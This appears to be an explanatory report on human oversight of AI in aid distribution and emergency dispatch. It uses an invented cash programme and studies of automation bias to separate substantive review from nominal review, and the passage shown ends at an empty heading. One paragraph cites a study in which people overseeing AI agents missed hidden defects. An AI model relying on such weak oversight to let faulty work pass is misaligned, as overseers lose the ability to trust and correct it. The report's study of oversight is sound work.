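# Meaningful human oversight of AI decisions in high-stakes settings with little redress

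## Who decides, who checks and who is affected when AI is used in a crisis

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person checks what the system produces and can step in when it is wrong. Aid agencies and emergency services now use AI to help decide who receives food or cash, which emergency call a dispatcher takes first and where hunger will worsen next. They usually promise that the software will only make suggestions and a member of staff will decide. This may not protect anyone if the staff member knows too little to spot a mistake, has only a few seconds for each case or lacks the authority to refuse a suggestion. In a crisis, the organisation may also depend on a single outside company for its system, and the people affected can rarely challenge the result.

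### From data to outcome

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, uses AI to find people who appear twice on its lists. WFP's *Every meal counts* sets out the steps. Staff record names and take photographs when families register. In an emergency, one person can easily end up with two records, because families move often, names vary by spelling and language, and agencies start work before their databases match. A program called the Enterprise Deduplication Service compares the records and flags pairs that seem to belong to the same person. A staff member then checks the flagged records and makes the final decision. Correct flags help WFP stop feeding one person twice. But if the program flags two sisters who look alike and share a family name, and the staff member accepts the flag, one of them may lose her food.

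A decision like this involves four parties. The *provider* is the organisation that builds, hosts or updates the AI system. The *operator* is the organisation that uses the system to make or shape decisions; EU law calls it the "deployer". The *reviewer* is the person whose job is to check the system's outputs and step in when they are wrong. The *affected person* is anyone whose aid, safety or information depends on the decision.

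With the duplicate checks, WFP is the operator and seems to be much of the provider too, since it runs the service as its own, on open-source models and without licence fees. Other operators rely more on outside providers. When the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, began testing chatbots for displaced people, it used language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and customer service software from Zendesk, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024). Vota (2026), in *Our Current Procurement Systems Buy Trucks, Not AI Software*, argues that aid organisations lose control of algorithmic systems at procurement, before any reviewer has seen an output.

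Accounts differ on who decides. WFP's acting director in Mali, Jacqueline Flentge, insists that the tool does not decide who gets assistance. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve, in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, a briefing meant to prepare for a shared assurance standard, write that AI already "determines who receives aid, who is flagged, who is excluded". Both descriptions can fit the same process. The reviewer makes the final decision on a flagged pair of records, but the software selects the pair, and the reviewer starts from its suggestion that both records belong to one person. How much the reviewer shapes the outcome has to be established for each operation, because the formal division of roles does not settle it.

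### What AI does in crisis response

Some of the uses that agencies advertise are routine by now and others are still trials, or plans.

In Somalia, WFP staff use HungerMap Live, a platform that combines data on rainfall, flood risk, market prices, conflict and nutrition to forecast where people will go hungry. According to DevelopmentAid's *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families*, the tools pointed staff to the district of Burhakaba, where WFP then gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. WFP can reach only one in ten Somalis in need, so giving one district higher priority probably means less aid for another.

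WFP's Anomaly Detection tool searches the records of its cash payments for signs of fraud and error. CERN openlab's *Use case 2* proposes adapting algorithms from CERN, the particle physics laboratory, for the same purpose. The duplicate checks are in regular use in Mali and on trial in seven other countries, including Afghanistan and Somalia. WFP has piloted a related tool for spotting anomalies in registrations and planned to extend it during 2026.

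Emergency call centres use AI more than many callers realise. In New Orleans, an AI tool has handled some 911 calls for two years. It takes a call only when dispatchers are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported, according to Northeastern University's *911 gets an AI assist*. Anyone calling about something else goes through to a human. Seattle's fire department uses Corti's software during live medical calls. The department told The Seattle Times (*Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls*, 2026) that the dispatcher keeps "the ultimate authority", but officials could not explain how they measure the tool's success. By then the department had been analysing calls with AI for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).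 Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals and includes centres that are only considering a tool.

After an earthquake or a storm, agencies need to know which buildings have collapsed. WFP says AI analysis of satellite images has cut the time this takes from three weeks to 48 hours. The Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*, which a WFP director co-wrote, adds that a method using free radar imagery helped get detailed damage maps to aid workers right after the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar.

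Forecasting is more developed for food insecurity than for displacement. WFP gives 60 days' warning of food security risks in more than 90 countries. With Google Research, it also forecasts household food consumption 30 days ahead. The Center for Global Development piece puts the accuracy of these forecasts at 95% but does not explain what counts as accurate. Floods are mainly one input among several in these systems. Agencies can track displacement but cannot yet predict it well. In one sudden emergency, WFP and the organisation Flowminder used mobile phone data to locate 70,000 newly displaced people, who then received rations. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) reports that Disha, a UN initiative with partners including Google and McKinsey, also analyses phone data to locate displaced people. The UN refugee agency's account of its AI work (UNHCR, 2026) describes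 a system for anticipating displacement as still an aspiration.

The most candid test an operator has published of AI in a crisis is of a chatbot that answers questions from people affected. *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why* (Annan, 2026) describes a six-month test by the IRC, where Annan heads research, of an assistant for its information service Signpost in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Moderators and protection officers scored the answers on whether they were safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Because roughly one answer in four still failed, the IRC had a human handle every response. The most sensitive questions never went to the model. UNHCR's equivalent for refugees is still in development.

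Finally, agencies use AI to analyse what field staff and other agencies write about people's needs. UNHCR's internal assistant, SHAPE, analyses reports and field observations. Staff used it in drafting the agency's 2026–2029 strategy for Bangladesh and double-checked the data and the outputs. GANNET SituationHub, a tool from the non-profit Data Friendly Space, summarises crises from a chosen set of sources. Mahanta and Johnson recount in *Beyond the algorithm* that after the Myanmar earthquake it took in government propaganda as if it were crisis news. A separate body, the Myanmar Information Management Unit, noticed this during a manual review, and staff removed the material. In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, the same tool kept merging Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how much worse conditions in Gaza were. An error like that can misdirect aid for a whole population, even though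 it involves no named individual.

### How far adoption has gone, and why

Aid workers who use AI mostly use it for writing, research and translation. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports on a January 2026 survey with 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries. Three quarters of respondents use AI tools daily or weekly, mostly commercial products such as ChatGPT. Fewer than 10% use AI for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite imagery. Only 9% describe AI as widely integrated in their organisation, while 23% say their organisation has an AI policy and 45% say it has none. The share reporting a policy is 13% at local organisations, whose staff are the heaviest daily users, and 39% at UN agencies. Respondents chose to take part, and people interested in AI were presumably keener to do so, so the usage figures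 are more likely too high than too low.

Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, in *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, likewise conclude that AI in the sector mainly supports internal information work and seldom frontline operations. Their study, a student project for the Austrian Red Cross, excluded logistics and aid distribution by design, so it is weak evidence about how common frontline uses are. The survey's low figure for forecasting and satellite tools does support their conclusion. But the number of staff who use a tool is a poor guide to how many people it affects, because a handful of analysts can run a duplicate check over every name on a country's register.

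A shortage of money explains much of the push to use AI. Annan says aid has shrunk by 25% since 2024. UNHCR asked donors for $8.5 billion for 2026 and had raised $2.9 billion by November, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026). It lowered its request to $7.1 billion for 2027. The essay *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity", a promise of efficiency to organisations that face more suffering with fewer resources. The IRC now uses AI in 20 projects, which it presents as a way to reach more people while aid falls. Emergency services give similar reasons. The New Orleans 911 authority, quoted in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), defended its tool by pointing to tight budgets and to posts that centres cannot fill even when they have the funding.

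Cuts also reduce the data available. WFP carried out 1.1 million survey interviews in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, and the number of its country offices that monitor food security in real time fell from 35 in 2022 to 18 in 2025, as the Center for Global Development piece records. Models can fill some of the gaps, but they learn from these interviews, and a sceptical analyst would also use the interviews to check their forecasts. An agency with less survey data therefore relies more on the model while being less able to check it, and it may well have fewer people to do the checking.

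### High stakes and little redress

A decision is *high-stakes* when a mistake does severe harm, is hard to reverse and takes effect quickly. A wrong tax bill can be ruinous, but it doesn't meet this definition because the deadline is usually some weeks away and the tax office can pay the money back. In contrast, later deliveries cannot undo a month that a family went without food, and an ambulance sent to the wrong address cannot recover the lost time.

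A *low-redress setting* is one in which affected people have little practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it or get it reversed, even though a telephone line for complaints may exist. According to WFP, when someone's cash fails to arrive in many of its programmes, the person contacts field staff, who search through Excel files or even paper records by hand. This often causes delay and raises the risk that the person loses the assistance altogether. That person at least knows that money is missing and whom to ask, whereas a family that never got onto the list because of a model's forecast may not know that there was a decision to question.

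High stakes and little redress tend to occur together in crises. Fleeing home leaves a family in need of aid and also without its papers, its address and the neighbours who could vouch for it. The family may end up where officials work in another language, and so be unable to read a notice explaining a decision even if one arrives. Aid often has only one supplier, so a household that loses its food ration in a camp will seldom find another agency handing out rations. People who live on a monthly payment also have good reason not to quarrel with whoever pays it, because they fear losing what they still receive. Annan, who wants aid organisations to go "all in" on AI, concedes that people in crisis are the least able to turn a technology down, dispute its mistakes or go elsewhere.

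Emergency calls only partly fit this pattern. A caller in Seattle could not have objected to software that the city had not disclosed, and nobody can appeal a decision during a cardiac arrest. Afterwards, however, the caller can turn to newspapers, elected officials and courts, which few refugees can do.

Limited redress harms the person who loses out and also deprives the operator of information, because complaints are one of the usual ways an organisation discovers its mistakes. If people who were wrongly cut off don't complain, their closed files look the same to the office as those of people who were rightly cut off. The reviewer may then be the last person who can catch the error.

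### An invented cash programme

The following invented case uses round numbers and combines these conditions. An aid agency, the operator, pays cash to 100,000 households. An AI model checks the register and recommends stopping aid to 10,000 of them. Of these recommendations, 1,500 are wrong because the households still qualify. Ending aid to one of those households is a *wrongful stop*. Nobody at the agency knows which recommendations are wrong.

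Ten reviewers have five days to check the list. For each household, a reviewer can accept the recommendation or *override* it (reject or change it). A single provider runs both the model and the agency's payment platform, so a dispute over the model could also endanger payments to the 90,000 households that the model left alone.

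## What separates substantive oversight from nominal oversight

Human oversight is *substantive* if it reliably changes the outcome when the system is wrong, and *nominal* if it is formally in place but would leave wrong outcomes unchanged. In the invented cash programme, the agency could truthfully tell its donors that a person approved every decision to stop a household's aid, even if the ten reviewers had accepted all 10,000 recommendations without reading them.

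Oversight is substantive rather than nominal if, had the AI's output been wrong, the reviewer would have changed what happened to the affected person. A reviewer who spots that a family's payment is being wrongly stopped and writes a note in the file has not changed the outcome if the payment stops anyway. The review has also failed if the family gets its money back because a cousin knows the programme manager, since the reviewer did not cause the correction.

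Researchers and regulators define substantive oversight in similar ways. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) defines effective oversight as the kind that "reliably reduces the risks" of using an AI system. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, contrasts a person who improves the decisions with a "symbolic gesture". An agency's promise that a member of staff has the final word doesn't show which kind of oversight it provides.

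### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and concludes from this that a reviewer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In each of the invented crisis cases below, the reviewer lacks only one of these.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a reviewer sees that a recommendation to stop a family's aid is wrong and clicks "reject". She is alert and well informed, and she wants the family to get its money, but the payment platform uses only the model's list, so her rejection has no effect. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of choice a pseudo-option. A similar problem arose in the UK in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About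 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Sterz and colleagues don't demand perfect knowledge, only enough for the task. In the earlier example of two sisters whom a duplicate check flags as one person, the reviewer can reject the flag, has all morning to decide and wants to get it right. But his screen shows only two similar photographs and a shared family name, and neither record has a phone number. He accepts the flag because nothing he can see suggests that they are two people.

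A reviewer has *self-control* if she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. For example, after an earthquake, an analyst might check software that labels buildings "standing" or "collapsed". The images are sharp enough to show the mistakes, one click corrects a label, and she badly wants rescuers to reach the right streets. But she has been awake for 30 hours and looks at a collapsed school without noticing the damage. Boredom can also weaken self-control. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators faulted the driver, and also faulted Uber for doing too little to make sure she kept watching the road.

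An overseer has *fitting intentions* if they want to reduce the risk and give other interests their due weight. Unfitting intentions need not be malicious, and they may come from the employer. Suppose a flood has cut off several villages and software ranks them for evacuation. An officer knows that one village is too low on the list. He is rested and has the authority to move it up, but he signs the list unchanged because his superiors judge him on speed. The same problem occurred on a large scale in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff could in theory override the notices, but management wanted volume, and many employees processed them without a proper review. The EDPS also cites experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their company's interests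 above fairness.

In real cases, the conditions are seldom this separate. The exhausted analyst has also lost some of her epistemic access, and Sterz and colleagues accept that self-control often comes before the other conditions. Separating the conditions is still useful because they call for different remedies. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups. Advisers could formally override it, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. More training would not have helped an adviser whose manager had banned overrides.

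According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so a reviewer who lacks one of them is not responsible for the error she missed, whatever her job description. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that legal scholars at a 2025 seminar on the subject thought any such threshold requires a normative judgement. This seems right, because an agency can measure how many wrongful stops its reviewers miss but cannot determine from that measurement how many it may accept.

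For humanitarian work, *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (Vinck and Pham, 2026) calls on agencies to specify what human review consists of instead of offering it as a general assurance. It says reviewers need authority to intervene, a technical and contextual understanding of the system's limitations, and access to records of its inputs and outputs, and that there must be accessible ways to appeal. The paper's evaluation of language models suggests why context matters. The models did reasonably well when people stated a need directly, such as hunger or shelter, but less well when fear, stigma or culture shaped how people described discrimination or danger. A reviewer who doesn't know how people in a particular camp talk about violence will probably miss the same things as the model.

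Most of this list matches the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. Authority is a form of causal power, and understanding and records provide epistemic access. Vinck and Pham don't mention the reviewer's alertness or motives, which is a gap given what happened under Robodebt. Sterz and colleagues don't mention appeals, presumably because an appeal is not a property of the reviewer. Appeals still belong on the list in aid work, because an appeal may be the only way for the sisters to tell the reviewer that they are two people.

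### How much oversight can achieve, and where it happens

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which also came out of the seminar, defines human oversight more broadly as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not exercising it. Someone must hold the role and be trained for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Severity matters because a reviewer who catches only a few errors may still do a lot of good if those errors would have left small children without food.

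Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness. At the level of *handover*, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The New Orleans 911 tool relies on handover when it passes on callers who are not reporting a known crash. Handover works only if the limit is detected, and the EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond them. *Error detection* requires a human to find wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. WFP's duplicate checks depend on it, since a wrong flag can look just like a right one. *Synergy* requires a human to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone. At its best, the human and the system together do better than either alone.

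The counterfactual test corresponds to error detection. It covers cases where the system is wrong, so a reviewer could pass it while changing many correct outputs to incorrect ones.

Oversight also takes place in several layers. In the cash programme, the ten reviewers form the real-time layer, because they can change a decision before it takes effect. In the systemic layer, someone looks at many decisions together. An analyst, for example, might notice that the model recommends twice as many stops in one district as in the next, which no single file would show, and have the model adjusted. That protects households in later rounds, but it doesn't help a family that has already lost this month's payment unless someone also reopens the file. In the compliance layer, an officer checks whether the agency is meeting its legal and contractual duties and can demand changes if it isn't. Adding overseers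 doesn't always improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case, they found that two people formally shared the oversight role and that each might leave the work to the other.

### A gate or a switch

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different arrangements. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting them by the human's causal role. A human is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and *on* the loop if decisions take effect by default but she can prevent or change them.

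The cash programme could use a gate, where a household's aid stops only after a reviewer approves the recommendation, or a switch, where aid stops on Friday unless a reviewer objects. The reviewer's screen might look almost the same in both cases, but when reviewers fall behind, families whose files nobody has opened keep their money under a gate and lose it under a switch. This is a strong argument for a gate when a decision takes something away from people who can hardly challenge it. For urgent help, a switch can be better, because an ambulance that waits for approval may come too late.

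Requiring a person to approve each decision offers no protection if that person approves everything. Baum and Laux don't count such a person as an overseer, because they reserve the term for people who are prepared and in a position to monitor the process and intervene. They argue that a capable person who can intervene when needed can protect better than a perfunctory approval step. The person who approves decisions can also be an overseer, but running a process every day can leave her too close to it to judge it well. Baum and Laux therefore recommend an independent overseer in the systemic or compliance layer.

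The timing of a review matters more than its frequency. In their account, a batch review still counts as real-time oversight if the decisions take effect only after the review. The five-day check in the cash programme therefore qualifies, but an audit a month later would not, since it could only change future decisions.

### The chain from error to correction

For a reviewer to change a wrong outcome, several things have to go right in a row. She has to examine the output, detect that it is wrong and act on what she has found, and her correction has to take effect before the harm is done. The number of errors that a review corrects is therefore a product:

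errors corrected = wrong outputs × share examined × share detected × share acted on × share taking effect in time

Each share refers only to the errors that got through the step before. The values that follow are illustrative, and a real programme would have to measure its own. Suppose the ten reviewers examine every file, so all 1,500 wrongful stops pass in front of someone. They recognise 20% of them as wrong, which makes 300. They override 80% of those, or 240, and let the rest go because they are unsure of their ground or of their manager. Of these overrides, 90% reach the payment platform in time:

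1,500 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 216

The review corrects 216 wrongful stops, or 14%. The other 1,284 households still qualify but lose their aid, even though a reviewer looked at every one of their files. None of the steps after detection looks bad on its own, but the review as a whole is hardly "reliable", and the oversight in this programme is much closer to nominal than to substantive.

The formula also helps to locate the weak point, which here is detection. If the reviewers detected every error and nothing else changed, they would correct 1,080. If they instead acted on every error they detected, they would correct 270, and if every override took effect in time, 240. Making both of these last two improvements would correct no more than 300 errors, because the reviewers never recognise the other 1,200.

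Detection matters most here only because it has the most room to improve. Suppose reviewers recognised 90% of the errors but dared to act on only 20% of those. They would correct 243 errors, almost the same number as before, but perfect detection would raise this only to 270, while perfect action would raise it to 1,215. An agency that pays for training before it knows whether its reviewers are failing to detect errors or failing to act on them may waste the money. Experiments on how well people detect errors can narrow the estimate of the detection rate, but whether reviewers dare to act depends on the particular office.

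Improving one step can also weaken another. Reviewers who spend twice as long on each file may recognise more errors, but if they then review only half as many files, they have to double their detection rate to catch the same number of errors.

### The cost of wrong overrides

Reviewers can also override correct recommendations. Of the 10,000 recommendations, 8,500 are correct. If reviewers override 2% of these, 170 households keep receiving money for which they no longer qualify. On a fixed budget, this leaves less money elsewhere. With the 240 justified overrides, that makes 410 overrides, about four in ten of which are mistakes.

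Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrongful stop is than a needless payment. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general rule from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell signal from noise. A checker should require stronger evidence to change an output as the share of correct outputs rises, but may accept weaker evidence as the harm from a missed error grows relative to the harm from a needless change.

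In the cash programme, accepting the whole list would cause 1,500 wrongful stops, and ignoring it would cause 8,500 needless payments. Ignoring the list is therefore better if one wrongful stop does more than 5.7 times as much harm as one needless payment. The review leaves 1,284 wrongful stops and 170 needless payments, which raises this threshold only to about 6.5. For a family with no other income, the ratio could well be higher.

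Efforts to make reviewers more critical can increase the number of wrong overrides. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against it may lead people to discount good outputs too, but add that overcorrection may serve the aim of reducing risk better than undercorrection. That is plausible when a programme can recover from a needless payment more easily than a family can recover from a month without food.

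### Hard cases for the test

A reviewer who rarely overrides the system because it is rarely wrong can still pass the test, since it concerns what she would have done with a wrong output. Baum and Laux reach the same conclusion. If a supervisor watches carefully and rightly leaves an output alone, she makes no causal difference to it, but a defective output "would have been" prevented, and they regard this as a large part of effective oversight.

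It is hard to tell whether a human reviewer is really checking a system's recommendations. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Without knowing how often those recommendations were right, nobody can tell whether the officers were using good judgement or deferring to the system. Deference is a reasonable suspicion, because people become less vigilant when errors are rare. Airports address this by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and telling screeners whether they caught them. An aid agency could do something similar by mixing files it knows to be wrong into reviewers' lists, as long as it removes them before any payment changes.

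A reviewer can also correct an error by luck. Suppose he opens the wrong file, overrides the decision in it by mistake, and so restores aid to a family that still qualifies. He changed the outcome, but he would not have done the same for the next family in that position. This is why the definition of substantive oversight requires the reviewer to change wrong outcomes *reliably*. The test has to cover the whole range of errors the system makes, and a single correction is weak evidence about that range.

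The most awkward case for the counterfactual test is a reviewer who overrides often and badly. If the reviewers in the cash programme overrode 30% of the recommendations at random, they would reverse 450 wrongful stops, compared with 240 for the careful reviewers, but they would also override 2,550 correct stops. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would pass the test, although the agency could get the same result by switching the model off. The test therefore needs a second question, which is whether the outcome would still have been right if the output had been right. Only a reviewer who does well on both questions is telling good outputs from bad ones, as synergy requires.

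### What an override rate can and cannot show

An override rate is easy to collect, because the software can log every click. Combined with an estimate of how often the system is wrong, it sets an upper limit on the share of errors the reviewers have corrected. In the cash programme, the 410 overrides are 4.1% of the recommendations, while 15% are wrong. Even if every override had been justified, at least 1,090 wrongful stops would have gone uncorrected. A rate of zero over many decisions, with a system known to make mistakes, shows that the oversight is nominal.

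The rate does not reveal how good the overrides were. Three teams could each override 410 recommendations with very different results:

| Team | Wrongful stops overridden | Correct stops overridden | Share of the 1,500 errors overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no wrong overrides | 410 | 0 | 27% |
| The reviewers in the example | 240 | 170 | 16% |
| Overrides at random | about 62 | about 348 | 4% |

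Signal detection theory can express the difference through a reviewer's *sensitivity*, d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she changes, the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that she changes, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The reviewers in the example have a hit rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so their d′ is about 1.06. The team that overrides at random has a d′ of zero.

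A reviewer's threshold, which is how much evidence she wants before she acts, is separate from her sensitivity. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual figures on accuracy and agreement with the AI can hide a shift in this threshold, and that the tool's design may cause the shift. An override rate has the same weakness. If it falls after an update, the system may have improved, or a new screen layout may have made reviewers more reluctant to object.

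A high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews, together with a qualitative review of cases. An article in the IAED Journal, which serves emergency dispatchers, advises call centres to do part of this by making call-takers record why they overrode the recommended code and having a quality unit review those calls. This would uncover bad overrides but not incorrect codes that call-takers accepted, because nobody goes back to those calls.

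An operator who wants to know whether reviewers accept the system's errors has to test for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the reviewers had training and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but the auditor risks assuming that the oversight works. In an empirical test, reviewers work with the system for a set time while someone records whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. This takes money and expertise, and the results may not apply in another setting.

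An aid agency may be able to carry out a modest version of this. In the cash programme, the reviewers accepted 9,590 recommendations. If field staff visited 200 of the affected households, chosen at random, they could expect to find about 26 that should not have lost their aid.

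## Whether the reviewer can tell that an output is wrong

In the invented cash programme, the ten reviewers recognise only 20% of the wrongful stops they review. Whether real reviewers would do better depends largely on what they know. A reviewer may know how the system works, for instance that the model treats a household with a salary as able to manage without aid. She may know the system's confidence in each recommendation, because the screen shows a probability next to it. Or she may know something about the family that isn't in the system, such as that the father lost his salaried job in March.

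She can tell that this recommendation is wrong only from the fact about the father's job. If she knows how the model works, she can tell where mistakes are likely, and if she knows its confidence, she can tell roughly how many to expect, but she still has to find out which families they affect. None of the experiments below directly compares all three kinds of knowledge, though their results mostly agree.

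### Correct alerts that changed little

Reviewers can go wrong by ignoring a correct output as well as by accepting a wrong one. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether emergency dispatchers act on correct alerts. At Copenhagen's emergency medical service, a machine-learning model listened to calls and flagged possible cardiac arrests. Over 16 months, the researchers randomised 5,242 flagged calls. The dispatcher saw an alert on the main screen in about half of them, while in the rest the software recorded the alert but hid it. The researchers then used a national registry to confirm which patients had a cardiac arrest. After exclusions, there were 318 arrests with a visible alert and 336 without one.

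Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests when they saw an alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). They were no faster with the alert, and they missed 22 arrests that the model had correctly flagged on their screens. The model could have helped them, because across all the calls it processed, it caught 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers.

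The dispatchers had good reason to doubt the alerts, because about 82% were false. An alert also contained no new information about the patient. As *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, the tool gave no explanation, so a dispatcher who hadn't already suspected an arrest could check the alert only against the caller's words.

The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit. The researchers had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised so many of these arrests that a gain of that size was impossible. The main comparison also covered only arrests the model had flagged, so it doesn't show how often dispatchers catch the ones the model misses.

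### What people and AI achieve together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as most reviewers do.

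When people were better at the task than the AI, combining the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

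Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a lot since. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update that covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. The results were much the same. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

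These averages combine two effects that matter differently for oversight, the mistakes people avoid because an output is correct and the mistakes they make because an output is wrong. An AI system that is usually right will raise the average even if people accept every error it makes.

### When the output is wrong

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists' accuracy. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.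 The suggestions were staged and wrong unusually often, so the size of the effect may differ in a real clinic.

Another experiment used a real AI system. Forty clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without, with a 14-day break in between. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But in 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help, the clinician had been right without the AI and switched to its wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

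That figure is a share of the clinicians' remaining errors, not of the AI's errors. The published breakdown lets us calculate how often the clinicians were right when the AI was wrong, which happened in 9.1% of the readings. Working alone, they had been right in 77% of those readings, and with the AI's wrong diagnosis in front of them they were right in 67%. So the AI misled them in a minority of the cases where it failed, while correct outputs raised their accuracy from 88% to 99%. This is a much better result than in the mammogram experiment, but the clinicians still gave a wrong diagnosis in about a third of the readings where the AI was wrong.

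The clinicians did not notice their own automation bias, and in interviews afterwards they denied that the AI had misled them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people overseeing AI agents, programs that carry out longer tasks on their own. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success in finding defects varied a lot. Reviewers' confidence and the number of checks they carry out are therefore poor measures of how well they detect errors.

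### Knowing that a system is biased

Reviewers can also fail to correct a system even when they don't trust it much, as the EU's Joint Research Centre found in an experiment with hiring and lending professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 of these professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. One group decided alone, another had recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, and a third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which AI they had, warned users of the generic one that it might lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's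 grade.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Those who chose without AI slightly favoured women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. Knowing how the system worked, including that it was biased, didn't lead them to correct it.

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, and they found that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. So reviewers can reject many of a system's outputs and still let its bias affect decisions.

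The professionals saw only characteristics that the generic AI also used, so they could not have known from the screen that it had misjudged a particular woman. This kind of bias is easier to detect in the systemic layer of oversight than in a single pair of applicants.

### Facts that the system lacks

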